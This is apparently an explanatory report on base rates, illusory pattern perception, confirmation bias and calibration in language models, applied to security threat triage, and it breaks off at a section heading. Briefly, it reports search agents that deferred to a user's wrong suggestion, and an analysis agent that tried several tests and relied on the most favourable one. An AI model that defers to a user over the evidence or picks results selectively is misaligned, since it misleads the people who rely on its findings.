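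An organisation could run the missing test on its own closed cases. It would first find a vivid detail, such as a recent row with a manager, that is about as common among real threats as among harmless cases. The model would then assess each file twice, with and without the detail, and any consistent difference would be the effect of vividness alone. Repeating the test with stated base rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 would show how much the rate changes the model's assessments. Leaving the rate out would show whether its output includes a request for it.

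## Do language models see patterns that are not there?

Researchers have recently adapted some classic psychology experiments to test whether language models see false patterns as people do. In the most direct comparison, *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave three tasks to nine models and to about 100 people per task. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and included several small open models. Each model did each task 100 times.

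In two of the tasks, participants chose between groups. In the animal task, they read 39 statements about two communities of animals and chose which one a new teammate should come from. Of these statements, 26 were about one community (18 good and 8 bad) and 13 were about the other (9 good and 4 bad), so 69% were good for each. The company task worked the same way. Participants read 16 good and 8 bad statements about one company and 8 good and 4 bad about the other, then chose whose shares to buy. In the connection task, participants read two short stories and rated how likely it was that the events in them were connected.

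| Task | People | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 | Neutral answer, according to Mai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the animals with fewer reports | 46% | 15% | 12% | 50% |
| Chose the company with fewer reports | 40% | 31% | 43% | 50% |
| Strength of connection, from 1 to 7 | 4.34 | 5.37 | 6.24 | 4 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that most models see illusory patterns more readily than people do. That conclusion depends on whether the neutral answers in the last column are right.

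### Is it wrong to prefer the group with more reports?

The 50% baseline assumes that equal proportions make the groups equally attractive. But the reports are only a sample of each group's behaviour. If every possible share of good behaviour is equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), the best estimate is (good reports + 1)/(total reports + 2), a formula that appeared in the debate over Hamilton and Gifford's experiment. This gives 19/28, or 0.679, for 18 good reports out of 26, and 10/15, or 0.667, for 9 out of 13. The group with more reports gets a slightly higher estimate because there is more evidence that it is better than average.

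A forced choice can turn that gap of one percentage point into a lopsided result, since anyone who always picks the higher estimate will pick the larger group every time. The 15% figure therefore doesn't show how big a difference the models perceived. The comparison with people has a related weakness, because a hundred answers from one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than a hundred people with different leanings. If the model leans slightly one way, most of its answers will too.

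Mai and colleagues ran a variant that partly meets this objection. They gave the larger animal community a slightly worse record of 16 good reports and 8 bad, and kept the smaller one at 9 good and 4 bad. Under a uniform prior, the estimates are now 0.654 for the larger community and 0.667 for the smaller, so the smaller is the better choice. The four models in this test still chose the smaller community only 22% to 35% of the time. In the company version, they chose the smaller and better company 35% to 57% of the time.

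A uniform prior therefore doesn't excuse the participants' answers, but a modestly stronger prior centred on one half does. Suppose a participant starts out as if they had already seen three good and three bad reports about each community. The estimates become 19/30 (0.633) for the larger group and 12/19 (0.632) for the smaller, so the larger group is ahead again. For the companies, five good and five bad imaginary reports are enough to have the same effect. Such a prior means expecting most groups to be middling, and nothing in the task makes that unreasonable.

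Another variant is harder to explain away. Here each animal community had 13 reports, but one had 9 good ones and the other only 7. Under a uniform prior the gap between the estimates is 13 points, compared with one point in the main task. A participant who compares estimates should therefore pick the better group at least as reliably as they pick the larger group in the main task. The four models did the opposite:

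| Model | Chose the larger group (equal quality) | Chose the better group (equal size) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68% | 61% |

A prior centred on one half would have to count as much as more than 100 imaginary reports to justify this. Part of the difference may come from the groups' labels. When both groups had the same number of reports and the same quality, GPT-4o chose the one with the smaller group's label only 37% of the time. Still, the models seem to give too much weight to the number of reports about the animals. The company results are weaker, since GPT-5.2 chose the smaller company 43% of the time whether or not the other had twice as many reports.

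Mai and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that the models often treated a larger number of good statements about a group as a sign that the group was better. In security work, the number of reports about a neighbourhood depends partly on how closely the police watch it. If most of the reports in a database were damaging, the same tendency could make the most closely watched neighbourhood look the worst, although the experiment did not test this.

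### Connecting events

In one story from the connection task, you notice a jump in emails between your boss and a coworker the day before a meeting about your promotion, and then you don't get the promotion. In the other, the families of three construction company owners check into the same guest house, and later all three companies raise their prices sharply. Ratings run from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("a great deal"), with 4 meaning "uncertain".

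The objection about sample size does not apply here, but the result depends on treating 4 as the correct rating. The stories have no single correct rating because they include no base rate. Rivals who meet and then all raise their prices may well be fixing them, so a 5 or 6 could be sensible. But an analyst who sees hundreds of such coincidences a week, nearly all of them innocent, should answer well below 4.

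Two rewritten versions of the stories give evidence that does not depend on the midpoint. In one, the timing was evidence against a connection, for instance because the promotion decision came before the emails. In the other, records proved the connection.

| Model | Timing counts against it | Original story | Records prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
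| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

The models did respond to the evidence, but all except Qwen rated the ambiguous story at least 80% of the way from the version with evidence against a connection to the version with proof. The scale stops at 7, which squeezes the top ratings together, but an analyst who saw only the score would struggle to tell a suspicious coincidence from a documented plot. The pattern extends beyond these two plots. When Mai and colleagues added eight more stories, the four models' averages over all ten ranged from 4.54 to 6.17.

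### Attempts to reduce the effect

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt narrowed the gap between models and people from 31 percentage points to 20 on the animal task and from 9 to 6 on the company task. It also lowered the models' average connection rating from 24% above the human average to 11% above it.

Mai and colleagues also tested a reminder on three small open models. For the group choices, they told each model to calculate each group's proportion of good reports, choose the group with the higher proportion and ignore the totals. One model then split its choices evenly between the animal communities, but the other two still chose the larger community about three times in four. The proportions were equal, so the instruction led to a tie, which a model could have broken by favouring a label.

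For the stories, the reminder was a request for alternative explanations and a warning against overconfidence. Average ratings fell by 17% to 26%. The drop may reflect general caution instead of better judgement, as with Zhong and colleagues' warnings about base rates. Mai and colleagues used the reminder only with the ambiguous stories, so the experiment does not show whether it would also lower the ratings of real connections.

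The most technical remedy changed the models' internal activations. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into features that people can try to label, such as one that responds to bad behaviour. Mai and colleagues found the ten features that the reminder changed most, then pushed them in the same direction as the reminder had while the model wrote its answer. Without any reminder in the prompt, Llama's choice of the smaller animal community rose from 17% to 35%, and its average connection rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48. Pushing ten randomly selected features also moved the results, to 29% and 5.31, which means that much of the effect did not depend on which features were chosen. A push five times as strong made about a third of the answers unusable.

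The paper suggests, based on which features changed, that the reminder shifts a model from surface details towards analysis. Such interpretations need care, because meaningful-looking patterns are easy to find inside a network. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, fed noisy location data into an untrained network and could still recover a rough world map from its activations. Researchers therefore need to compare the patterns they find with what a random network would produce.

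### When the question assumes a pattern

Sometimes the prompt implies that there is a pattern. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, gave five models 100 random series of numbers, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49, and asked them to explain "the regularity". On average, the models called the series random only 12.8% of the time. They often invented rules that did not fit the numbers, some involving tarot cards or telephone country codes. When the prompt included "random" as an acceptable answer, the average rose to 75.8%.

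The extra sentence helped some models less than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 17% to 30%. A separate check might catch some of the remaining errors, since OpenAI's o3, which also graded the answers, accepted only 52 of its own 100 original explanations. For an analyst, the easiest precaution is to ask whether anything links five incidents, rather than what links them, and to state that "nothing" is an acceptable answer.

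In an earlier test, *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024) asked three models to write catchy news headlines for 100 summaries of meaningless correlations, including one between UFO sightings in Utah and US patents. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini presented the correlation as causal in 34% and 35% of their headlines, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so less often. All three did so more often when the user mistakenly described the finding as causal. However, asking for a catchy headline invites exaggeration, so the test is weak evidence of what the models would conclude in a sober report.

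The follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), gave the same models lists of 20 to 100 patients instead of headlines. The lists contained all four counts needed to judge a cue. People who took a medicine recovered exactly as often as people who did not, so the likelihood ratio was 1. When asked to rate the medicine's effectiveness out of 100, GPT-4o-mini gave an average of 76, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 41 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33.

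Carro and colleagues treat any rating above 0 as an illusion, which is too strict, because data from a few dozen patients cannot prove that a medicine does nothing, and models may avoid the ends of a scale. But an average of 76 is hard to defend. Background knowledge cannot explain it, because invented medicines scored no lower than real ones. These models are now two years old, and the prompt did not ask them to reason step by step.

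### Looking only for support

A false pattern survives longer if nobody looks for evidence against it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason for language models. The model sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes new triples to test. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, guesses "rising even numbers" and tries only triples like 8, 10, 12 will never discover that the rule allows any rising numbers.

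All 11 model set-ups proposed more triples that fitted their guess than triples that broke it. Set-ups that proposed more triples that broke their guess tended to find the rule more often. Jhaveri and colleagues report that prompts designed to counter the preference for fitting triples raised average success from 42% to 56%, which matches the averages for the six set-ups that reasoned before answering. Among the five that answered directly, a prompt to consider opposites raised average success from 19% to 25%, but a prompt to track two complementary rules lowered it to 13%.

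Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, came closer to the way an investigation works. Their agents answered questions about fictional people and events by searching a small collection of documents, with a limit of eight searches and document openings. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. The suggestion reduced accuracy in six of the nine models with usable results:

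| Model | Accuracy lost, in percentage points | Where the process mainly failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Its searches found less evidence for the right answer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Its searches found less evidence for the right answer |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | It opened fewer documents supporting the right answer |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | It opened the evidence but still answered wrongly |
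| GLM-5 | 21.2 | It opened the evidence but still answered wrongly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | It opened the evidence but still answered wrongly |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | None detected | |

The search tool probably caused some of the damage. It matched keywords, so a query containing the suggested name returned documents that mentioned it. An investigator who searches for a suspect will have the same problem. Deference to the user may also have contributed, since the agents' own initial guesses had smaller and less consistent effects.

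Xiao and Yu then told the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis. Analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique taught to intelligence analysts, has the same aim. Accuracy rose by 30 points for GLM-5 and 23 for Qwen3-Next, but MiniMax opened more of the contrary evidence and became 10.5 points less accurate. A team therefore can't assume that such an instruction will help its own model, and can't tell whether it helped by counting how many contrary documents the agent opens.

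The order of the search results also affected the models' answers. Putting a document supporting the wrong answer at the top of the first page, above one supporting the right answer, clearly increased wrong answers in nine of ten models, by 8 to 66 points. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had a detectable effect on only one of them.

### Coincidences without bias

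Large searches produce false patterns even when the judgement behind them is unbiased. If a model searches the files of 200 people for links between any two of them, it compares 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If two unrelated people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing some coincidence, such as calling the same rarely used number in the same week, about 20 pairs will share it by luck.

Each of those pairs looks striking by itself, because the odds against it were about 1,000 to 1. If one additional pair is plotting together and shows the same coincidence, only one flagged pair in 21 is real. As with other rare threats, the starting odds are so low (1 to 19,899) that a likelihood ratio of 1,000 still leaves any flagged pair unlikely to be real. Doubling the list to 400 people roughly quadruples the number of pairs, to 79,800, and checking the original list for 50 such coincidences produces about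 1,000 chance matches. To expect only one false link in every 20 searches of the original list, the team would need a coincidence with a chance of about 1 in 400,000.

A language model can compare far more files than an analyst can and find kinds of coincidence that nobody listed in advance. If its report describes three links that seem remarkable but omits how many comparisons the model made, the reader cannot tell whether they are.

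Repeatedly analysing the same data causes a similar problem. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models data from experiments with no true effect and let them revise their analysis over ten rounds. The models reported a statistically significant effect 11.1% of the time, when the expected rate was 5%. Their first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, had a rate of 7.5%, so repeated searching added 3.6 percentage points. The rate was 6.8% when the models had to commit to an analysis of each batch of data before seeing its outcomes. A threat team could likewise decide which coincidences count as suspicious before giving the model the files.

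### Checking against shuffled data

To measure how often a model finds links in data that contain none, a team can randomly reassign the phone numbers, dates or addresses among the people in copies of its files. The totals stay the same, but the real links disappear. The team then asks the model the same question about the real and shuffled files. If the model reports 21 links in the real files and an average of 20 in the shuffled ones, chance can account for nearly all of the 21.

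*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of check on GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI model that writes and runs its own analyses. For each of 11 research questions, the model analysed the real data 100 times and shuffled data 100 times, answering each time on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). On the shuffled data, where there was nothing to find, its average answer to each question was between 7 and 32, so it usually answered no. It sometimes gave a strong yes anyway, because it misinterpreted statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

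On the real data, five questions got a yes that was stable and clearly different from the answers on shuffled data. Five others averaged a no. The last, about class sizes and school results, averaged a weak yes of 56, but its answers varied widely and overlapped too much with those on shuffled data to be clearly different. All 11 questions got a yes in at least one run, so a team that ran the analysis only once could have gotten a yes to any of them. For most questions, five to ten runs were enough to reach a stable answer, but the closest calls needed 50 or more.

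Shuffling is of limited use in threat work because it breaks innocent links as well as sinister ones. Colleagues call the same switchboard and relatives share an address, so real files will contain more links than shuffled ones even if nobody is planning anything. Finding more links in the real files shows that the links are not due to chance, but it does not show that they are dangerous. A stricter version would swap records only between people in the same town or workplace, which preserves more of the ordinary connections. The team should also plant a few known links in the shuffled files, because otherwise a model that never reports a link would pass the test.

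## Can a model's stated probability be trusted for rare events?

A triage model can attach a probability to each alert instead of a plain yes or no. An analyst who reads "90%" will expect nine in ten such alerts to be real. That expectation is correct if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. One in a hundred of the alerts that such a model rates at 1% is also real.

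### How a good score can hide a useless model

Researchers often show calibration in a reliability diagram. They sort cases into groups by stated probability, then plot each group's average stated probability against the share of its cases that turned out to be real. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the points' average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each group.

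The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a real threat and 0 for a harmless case. A stated probability of 90% has a squared error of 0.01 if the threat is real and 0.81 if the case is harmless. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 alerts are real, a base rate of 1 in 1,000. The example detector, with its recall of 99% and false-positive rate of 1%, would flag 99 real threats and 999 harmless cases, so about 9% of its flags would be right. Here is how it compares with some constant answers:

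| Stated probability | Brier score | Real threats singled out |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | 0.00100 | 0 of 100 |
| Always 0.1% | 0.00100 | 0 of 100 |
| Always 1% | 0.00108 | 0 of 100 |
| 9% for flagged cases, almost 0% for the rest | 0.00091 | 99 of 100 |
| 90% for flagged cases, almost 0% for the rest | 0.00811 | 99 of 100 |

If 0.1% of alerts are real threats, a model that always answers 0.1% has a nearly perfect Brier score and no calibration error, but its answers don't help anyone choose which alert to open. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about confidence in answers, noting that a model that always gives its own average accuracy has zero calibration error but assigns right and wrong answers identical scores. A triage model that assigns 0.9 to every alert also fails to distinguish real threats from false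 alarms, and it is badly calibrated.

The well-calibrated detector finds 99 of the 100 threats, but its Brier score is less than 0.0001 better than the baseline score for always stating the base rate. If the detector says 90% where it should say 9%, it still finds the same 99 threats, but its score is eight times worse than the baseline. A Brier score for rare events therefore means little unless it is compared with this baseline, which the well-calibrated detector beats by about 9%. Recall and precision are much better measures of how useful the detector would be to a security team.

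Reliability diagrams have a similar limitation. They commonly group predictions into ten ranges of equal width, the lowest running from 0% to 10%. The well-calibrated detector's flagged cases (9%) and unflagged cases (almost 0%) would all fall into that range, so the diagram would show a single dot in the corner. Dividing the scale at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% would separate them.

Checking very small probabilities also takes a lot of cases. If a model correctly gives each of 1,000 alerts a 0.1% chance of being real, there is a 37% chance that none of them is, and a team that found none could not tell whether the right figure was 0.1% or 0.01%. With 100,000 such alerts, the team would expect about 100 real ones, and the count would usually fall between about 80 and 120. The team would also need to investigate a random sample of the alerts it normally closes, because otherwise it would not learn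 how many of those were real.

### Stated confidence and answer probabilities

There are two common ways to get a probability from a language model. One is to ask the model for it, which gives its stated confidence. The other is to read the probabilities the model computes for each possible next word, such as "threat" or "harmless".

Most recent research on calibration measures how confident a model is that its own answer is right. This differs from the probability of a threat, and the difference matters when threats are rare. A model that closes an alert with 99% confidence implies a 1% chance that the alert is real. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, even this high confidence overstates the probability of a threat tenfold for an ordinary alert.

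ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several had reasonable accuracy but still scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing, which is possible because the Brier score punishes confident mistakes so heavily. A team therefore can't pick the model with the best test results and assume that its probabilities are the most reliable.

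Small models, which organisations can run on their own computers to keep case files in-house, do worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Answer probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that stated confidence can be better calibrated than answer probabilities in models trained on human feedback. Both findings can be true, since stated confidence may be closer to the average success rate while answer probabilities rank the answers better.

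The problem may be more in how models report their confidence than in what they compute internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activations contained well-calibrated information about accuracy, but along a direction almost unrelated to the one that carried stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Adjusting the activations so that the stated figure matched the internal estimate reduced calibration error in every model tested. A team that can only send prompts to a vendor's model cannot make this adjustment.

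The nearest evidence in these three papers comes from medicine, as none of them is about rare threats. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models the clinical findings of 2,000 real patients and asked for five possible diagnoses, each with a stated confidence. Eight small models put the right diagnosis first in about 40% of cases of less rare diseases. For ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000, none of the eight managed more than 4.6%. Their stated confidence did not fall to match and remained far too high. Qwen-32B's confidence was still good at ranking right diagnoses above wrong ones, while in others it was little better than chance.

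Lack of knowledge explains part of this. Every patient in the study had some disease, so the models were not tested on a mostly healthy population, and a model may fail on an ultra-rare disease because its training data barely covers it. Larger models did better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 18.6% of the ultra-rare cases right, and 22.4% when it reasoned first. But a new kind of attack presents a security team with the same combination of an unfamiliar case and a confident estimate.

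### Does success at forecasting carry over?

Forecasting tournaments give the most encouraging evidence about models' probabilities. Their questions concern events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly sets bots built around language models against professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

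The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. On a typical yes-or-no question, a team trailing by 20 points gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the other team did, while a team trailing by 0.26 points gave it about 0.3% less.

The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could be several points better despite the statistical tie. The bot team that tied was also selected from the 274 bots, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A company that asks one model one question does not get the benefit of selecting bots and averaging their forecasts.

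The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reports that models probably now match people with exceptional forecasting records. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened, so these results suggest that models do not ignore base rates altogether.

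These results provide very little evidence about 1-in-1,000 events, though. In the spring season, a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes, and the professionals and bots had only 99 scored questions in common. Even if all 99 had been about events with a true chance of 1 in 1,000, there would have been a 91% chance that none happened.

The scoring would also barely penalize a mistake that matters a great deal in triage. Suppose the true chance is 0.1% and a bot estimates 1%. On that question, the bot would score an average of about 0.7 points lower than a forecaster who estimated 0.1%. If five questions in a hundred were like this, the bot's overall average would fall by about 0.03 points, a hundredth of the standard error. In a stream of 100,000 alerts, the same mistake would mean expecting 1,000 threats when there are 100.

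A bot can search the news for a question about an election or a company, but an alert about one employee's laptop has no press coverage. Alexander says researchers still have to find out how success on traditional questions will carry over to other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens.

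### Correcting for a different base rate

Sometimes a model's probability is wrong because the model learned from cases with a different base rate. Developers often tune a model (train it further) on labelled examples with equal numbers of real and harmless cases, as in many test sets. The model's probabilities may be perfectly calibrated for that mixture but far too high for live cases, where real threats are rare.

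The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the correction. The model's odds are the training odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. Dividing by the training odds leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by the odds in the live stream gives the right answer:

corrected odds = model's odds × (deployment prior odds / training prior odds)

A model tuned on balanced data has training odds of 1 to 1. If 1 case in 1,000 is real in deployment, the prior odds are 1 to 999. An answer of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 999, or about 0.9%, after correcting for the lower prior.

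| Answer from the model tuned on balanced data | Corrected for 1 real case in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% |

The lower rows of the table show that, after the correction, 99% means one real case in eleven and 99.9% means one in two, although most people reading an alert would care little about the difference between the two figures. A model that rounds to whole percentages loses this distinction. One that rounds up to 100% makes the correction impossible, because infinite odds stay infinite whatever the base rate. Jhang found that models asked for a single number often choose the very end of the scale, which is therefore a problem here as well. Answer probabilities are finer-grained, so they are usually a better starting point if the team can get them.

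The formula also needs a training base rate, and a general-purpose model that has only been prompted has no obvious one, because nobody tuned it on a known mixture of thefts and ordinary work. The team would have to estimate the correction by comparing the model's probabilities with the outcomes of its own closed cases. If the prompt already states that 1 case in 1,000 is real, the model may have used that figure, in which case applying the full correction would count the rarity twice.

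Most importantly, the correction works only if real threats and harmless cases each look the way they did in the training data, and only their proportions differ. Suppose 45% of the thefts and 5% of the harmless sessions in the training data happened at night. Night-time copying then has a likelihood ratio of 9, which by itself supports the 90% answer above. If 45% of harmless sessions also happen at night at a company with a large night shift, the likelihood ratio there is 1, and the correct probability is 0.1% instead of 0.9%.

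Pollanen analyses a case of this kind in pretrial risk assessment. Heavily policed communities accumulate more recorded "risk factors", such as past arrests, even among people who will not commit a violent offence. In Pollanen's model, two groups have the same rate of violence, but a high score is weaker evidence of future violence in the group that the police watch more closely. Changing the prior cannot correct this difference, because both groups already have the same prior.

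### What recalibration cannot do

The base rate correction is one form of recalibration, which means converting a model's scores into probabilities that better match what happens. More general methods learn the conversion from cases with known outcomes. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, applied two of them to conventional classifiers, not language models, on a public dataset of network traffic. One fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and the other, isotonic regression, fits a series of steps that never go down. The paper plots reliability diagrams before and after recalibration. Even a perfect diagram would show calibration only for the share of attacks in that dataset, which may differ from the share on a live network.

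Suppose a model ranks a team's ten alerts from most to least suspicious. Recalibration might change the top score from 90% to 0.9% and the next from 80% to 0.4%, but the order stays the same, so a team with time for three alerts will open the same three. Pollanen's proof that recalibration leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged rests on this fact. Isotonic regression can even lose information, because each flat step gives the same probability to cases that the original scores ranked differently.

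Calibrated probabilities are still useful. An analyst who sees 0.9% will not treat the alert as near-proof, and a manager can weigh that probability against the cost of an investigation. If the cut-off stays at 50%, recalibration will also change how many alerts the team opens, but it will not make the model better at distinguishing threats from harmless cases.

The proof covers a single conversion applied to every case. Correcting each source separately can improve the order of the alerts, because it adds information about how often each source's alerts are real. Suppose the model tuned on balanced data gives 90% to an alert from a source where 1 in 10,000 alerts is real, and 50% to an alert from a source where 1 in 100 is real. The corrected probabilities are about 0.09% and 1%, so the team should open the second alert first.

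Jiang and colleagues give a simple way to calculate the most that better confidence estimates could achieve. If a system is right on a share p of all cases and the user accepts its answer on a share c of them, at most p/c of the accepted answers can be right, even if confidence ranks every right answer first. For the small models, p was at most 4.6% on ultra-rare diseases, so if a doctor accepted a tenth of the diagnoses, at most 46% of those could be right. A similar limit applies to an alert queue. If a team investigates 100 cases and the stream contains 10 real threats, precision cannot exceed 10%, however the alerts are ranked.

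A different signal can help where rescaling the old one cannot. Jiang and colleagues also tested Exomiser, a conventional diagnostic program, on the ultra-rare cases. Its first answer was right 13.3% of the time, and its top score didn't reliably indicate which answers to accept. The gap between its top two scores was more useful. Among the 10% of cases with the widest gap, 29.0% of first answers were right. However, Jiang and colleagues proved that unlabelled scores alone can't show whether switching to the gap will help, so a team would need to test it on cases with known outcomes.

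Another option is to train a second model to correct the first one's mistakes. In *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) had a small language model predict from patients' notes whether each patient would have a cardiac arrest, and write out its reasoning. A conventional classifier then used the notes and the reasoning to label each prediction right or wrong, and reversed those it labelled wrong. They report much better results on test data, particularly in precision, for both these notes and a set of consumer finance complaints.

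Their formula shows when the method would reduce accuracy. In their example, the language model is right 70% of the time, and the classifier recognises 80% of its right predictions and 75% of its wrong ones. Reversing the predictions that the classifier labels wrong raises accuracy to 78.5%. If the language model were right 99% of the time, as it could be by always predicting that nothing will happen, the same classifier would lower accuracy to 80%, because it would reverse many correct predictions. Checking for rare mistakes therefore has the same base rate problem as detecting rare threats.

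### When the base rate moves

All these corrections need a figure for the current base rate, and it can change quickly. Japan's privacy regulator requires companies to report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent leaks through unauthorised access, gives these counts:

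| Month in 2026 | Reports |
|---|---|
| April | 166 |
| May | 163 |
| June | 185 |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
| September | 303 |
| October, first 16 days | 830 |

Companies filed an average of 5.6 reports a day from April to June and 52 a day in the first half of October. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the total since April as 2,094, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, and says that many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI tools.

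Suppose a Japanese company set its prior at 1 in 1,000 in the spring, and the odds that one of its alerts was a real attack then rose ninefold. An alert with a corrected probability of 0.9% under the old prior should now have one of about 7.5%.

But a ninefold rise in reports does not mean that every company's base rate rose ninefold, because a base rate is a share of alerts, not a count of leaks. If automated attacks also set off nine times as many false alarms, the share would stay the same. The counts are also preliminary and leave out reports made through other ministries, including those for finance and telecoms. The Personal Information Protection Commission notes that when a company has outsourced its data handling, the company and its contractor may both report the same event.

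A single attack can also produce many reports. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a 13 November attack on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that one attack would add more reports than the regulator received from 1 April to 16 October. An analyst who treated them as 2,200 separate attacks would greatly overestimate the danger to companies that had never used KARTE and underestimate it for those that had.

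The same article cites a survey by MM Research Institute that counted 237 breaches in November, 52 of them through outsourced business services. Until the summer, fewer than 10 a month had come through such services. A single national base rate would not reflect this shift, so a company would do better to keep a separate one for alerts that involve its suppliers.

Even the best forecasters can miss a change of this kind. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics) by the end of the year. AI then solved one. That alone is little evidence that the forecasts were poor, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

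A team can update its prior from its own confirmed cases, but this is slow when there are few of them. With 2,000 alerts a week and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would expect two real cases a week. Chance alone would produce six or more in a week about once a year, so one such week is weak evidence of a campaign. A ninefold rise, to about 18 cases a week, would be obvious almost at once, provided that the team investigates alerts that quickly and counts 18 alerts from one compromised supplier as a single event.

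## What happens when language models sort security alerts?

A company's computers record huge numbers of events every day, and almost none belong to an attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that this makes the false-positive rate, rather than recall, the main limit on an intrusion detector. Axelsson imagined a small office network with a million log records and two attacks a day. Each attack left traces in about ten records, so the base rate was 1 in 50,000.

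On that network, a detector that flagged every attack record and only 1 in 100,000 harmless records would have a precision of 67%. Its precision would fall to 58% if its recall fell to 70%, but to 17% if its false-positive rate rose to 1 in 10,000. Axelsson doubted that any detector could keep its false-positive rate as low as 1 in 100,000 and still catch at least half of the attacks. With two attacks a day, even a limit of 100 false alarms a day would mean that only about 2% of alarms are real.

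Axelsson also described the reverse effect. Because nearly every record is harmless, nearly every record that sets off no alarm is harmless too, whatever the detector's recall. A team therefore can't judge a triage system by how often the alerts it closes prove harmless.

Analysts have since described their queues in similar terms. A 2022 study of their views by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic has "99% False Positives" in its title. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites that figure alongside industry reports that only 40% to 45% of alerts are false.

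Estimates like these depend on what counts as a real threat. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how companies narrow their alert rules, cites measurements that Yang and colleagues made in a working security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's computers. The centre received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. True attacks made up 0.01% of them, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were failed attempts, and 49% correctly flagged activity that had a legitimate business reason. The base rate is therefore 0.01% if only true attacks count, and about 27% if failed attempts count too.

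### Five ways of organising one model

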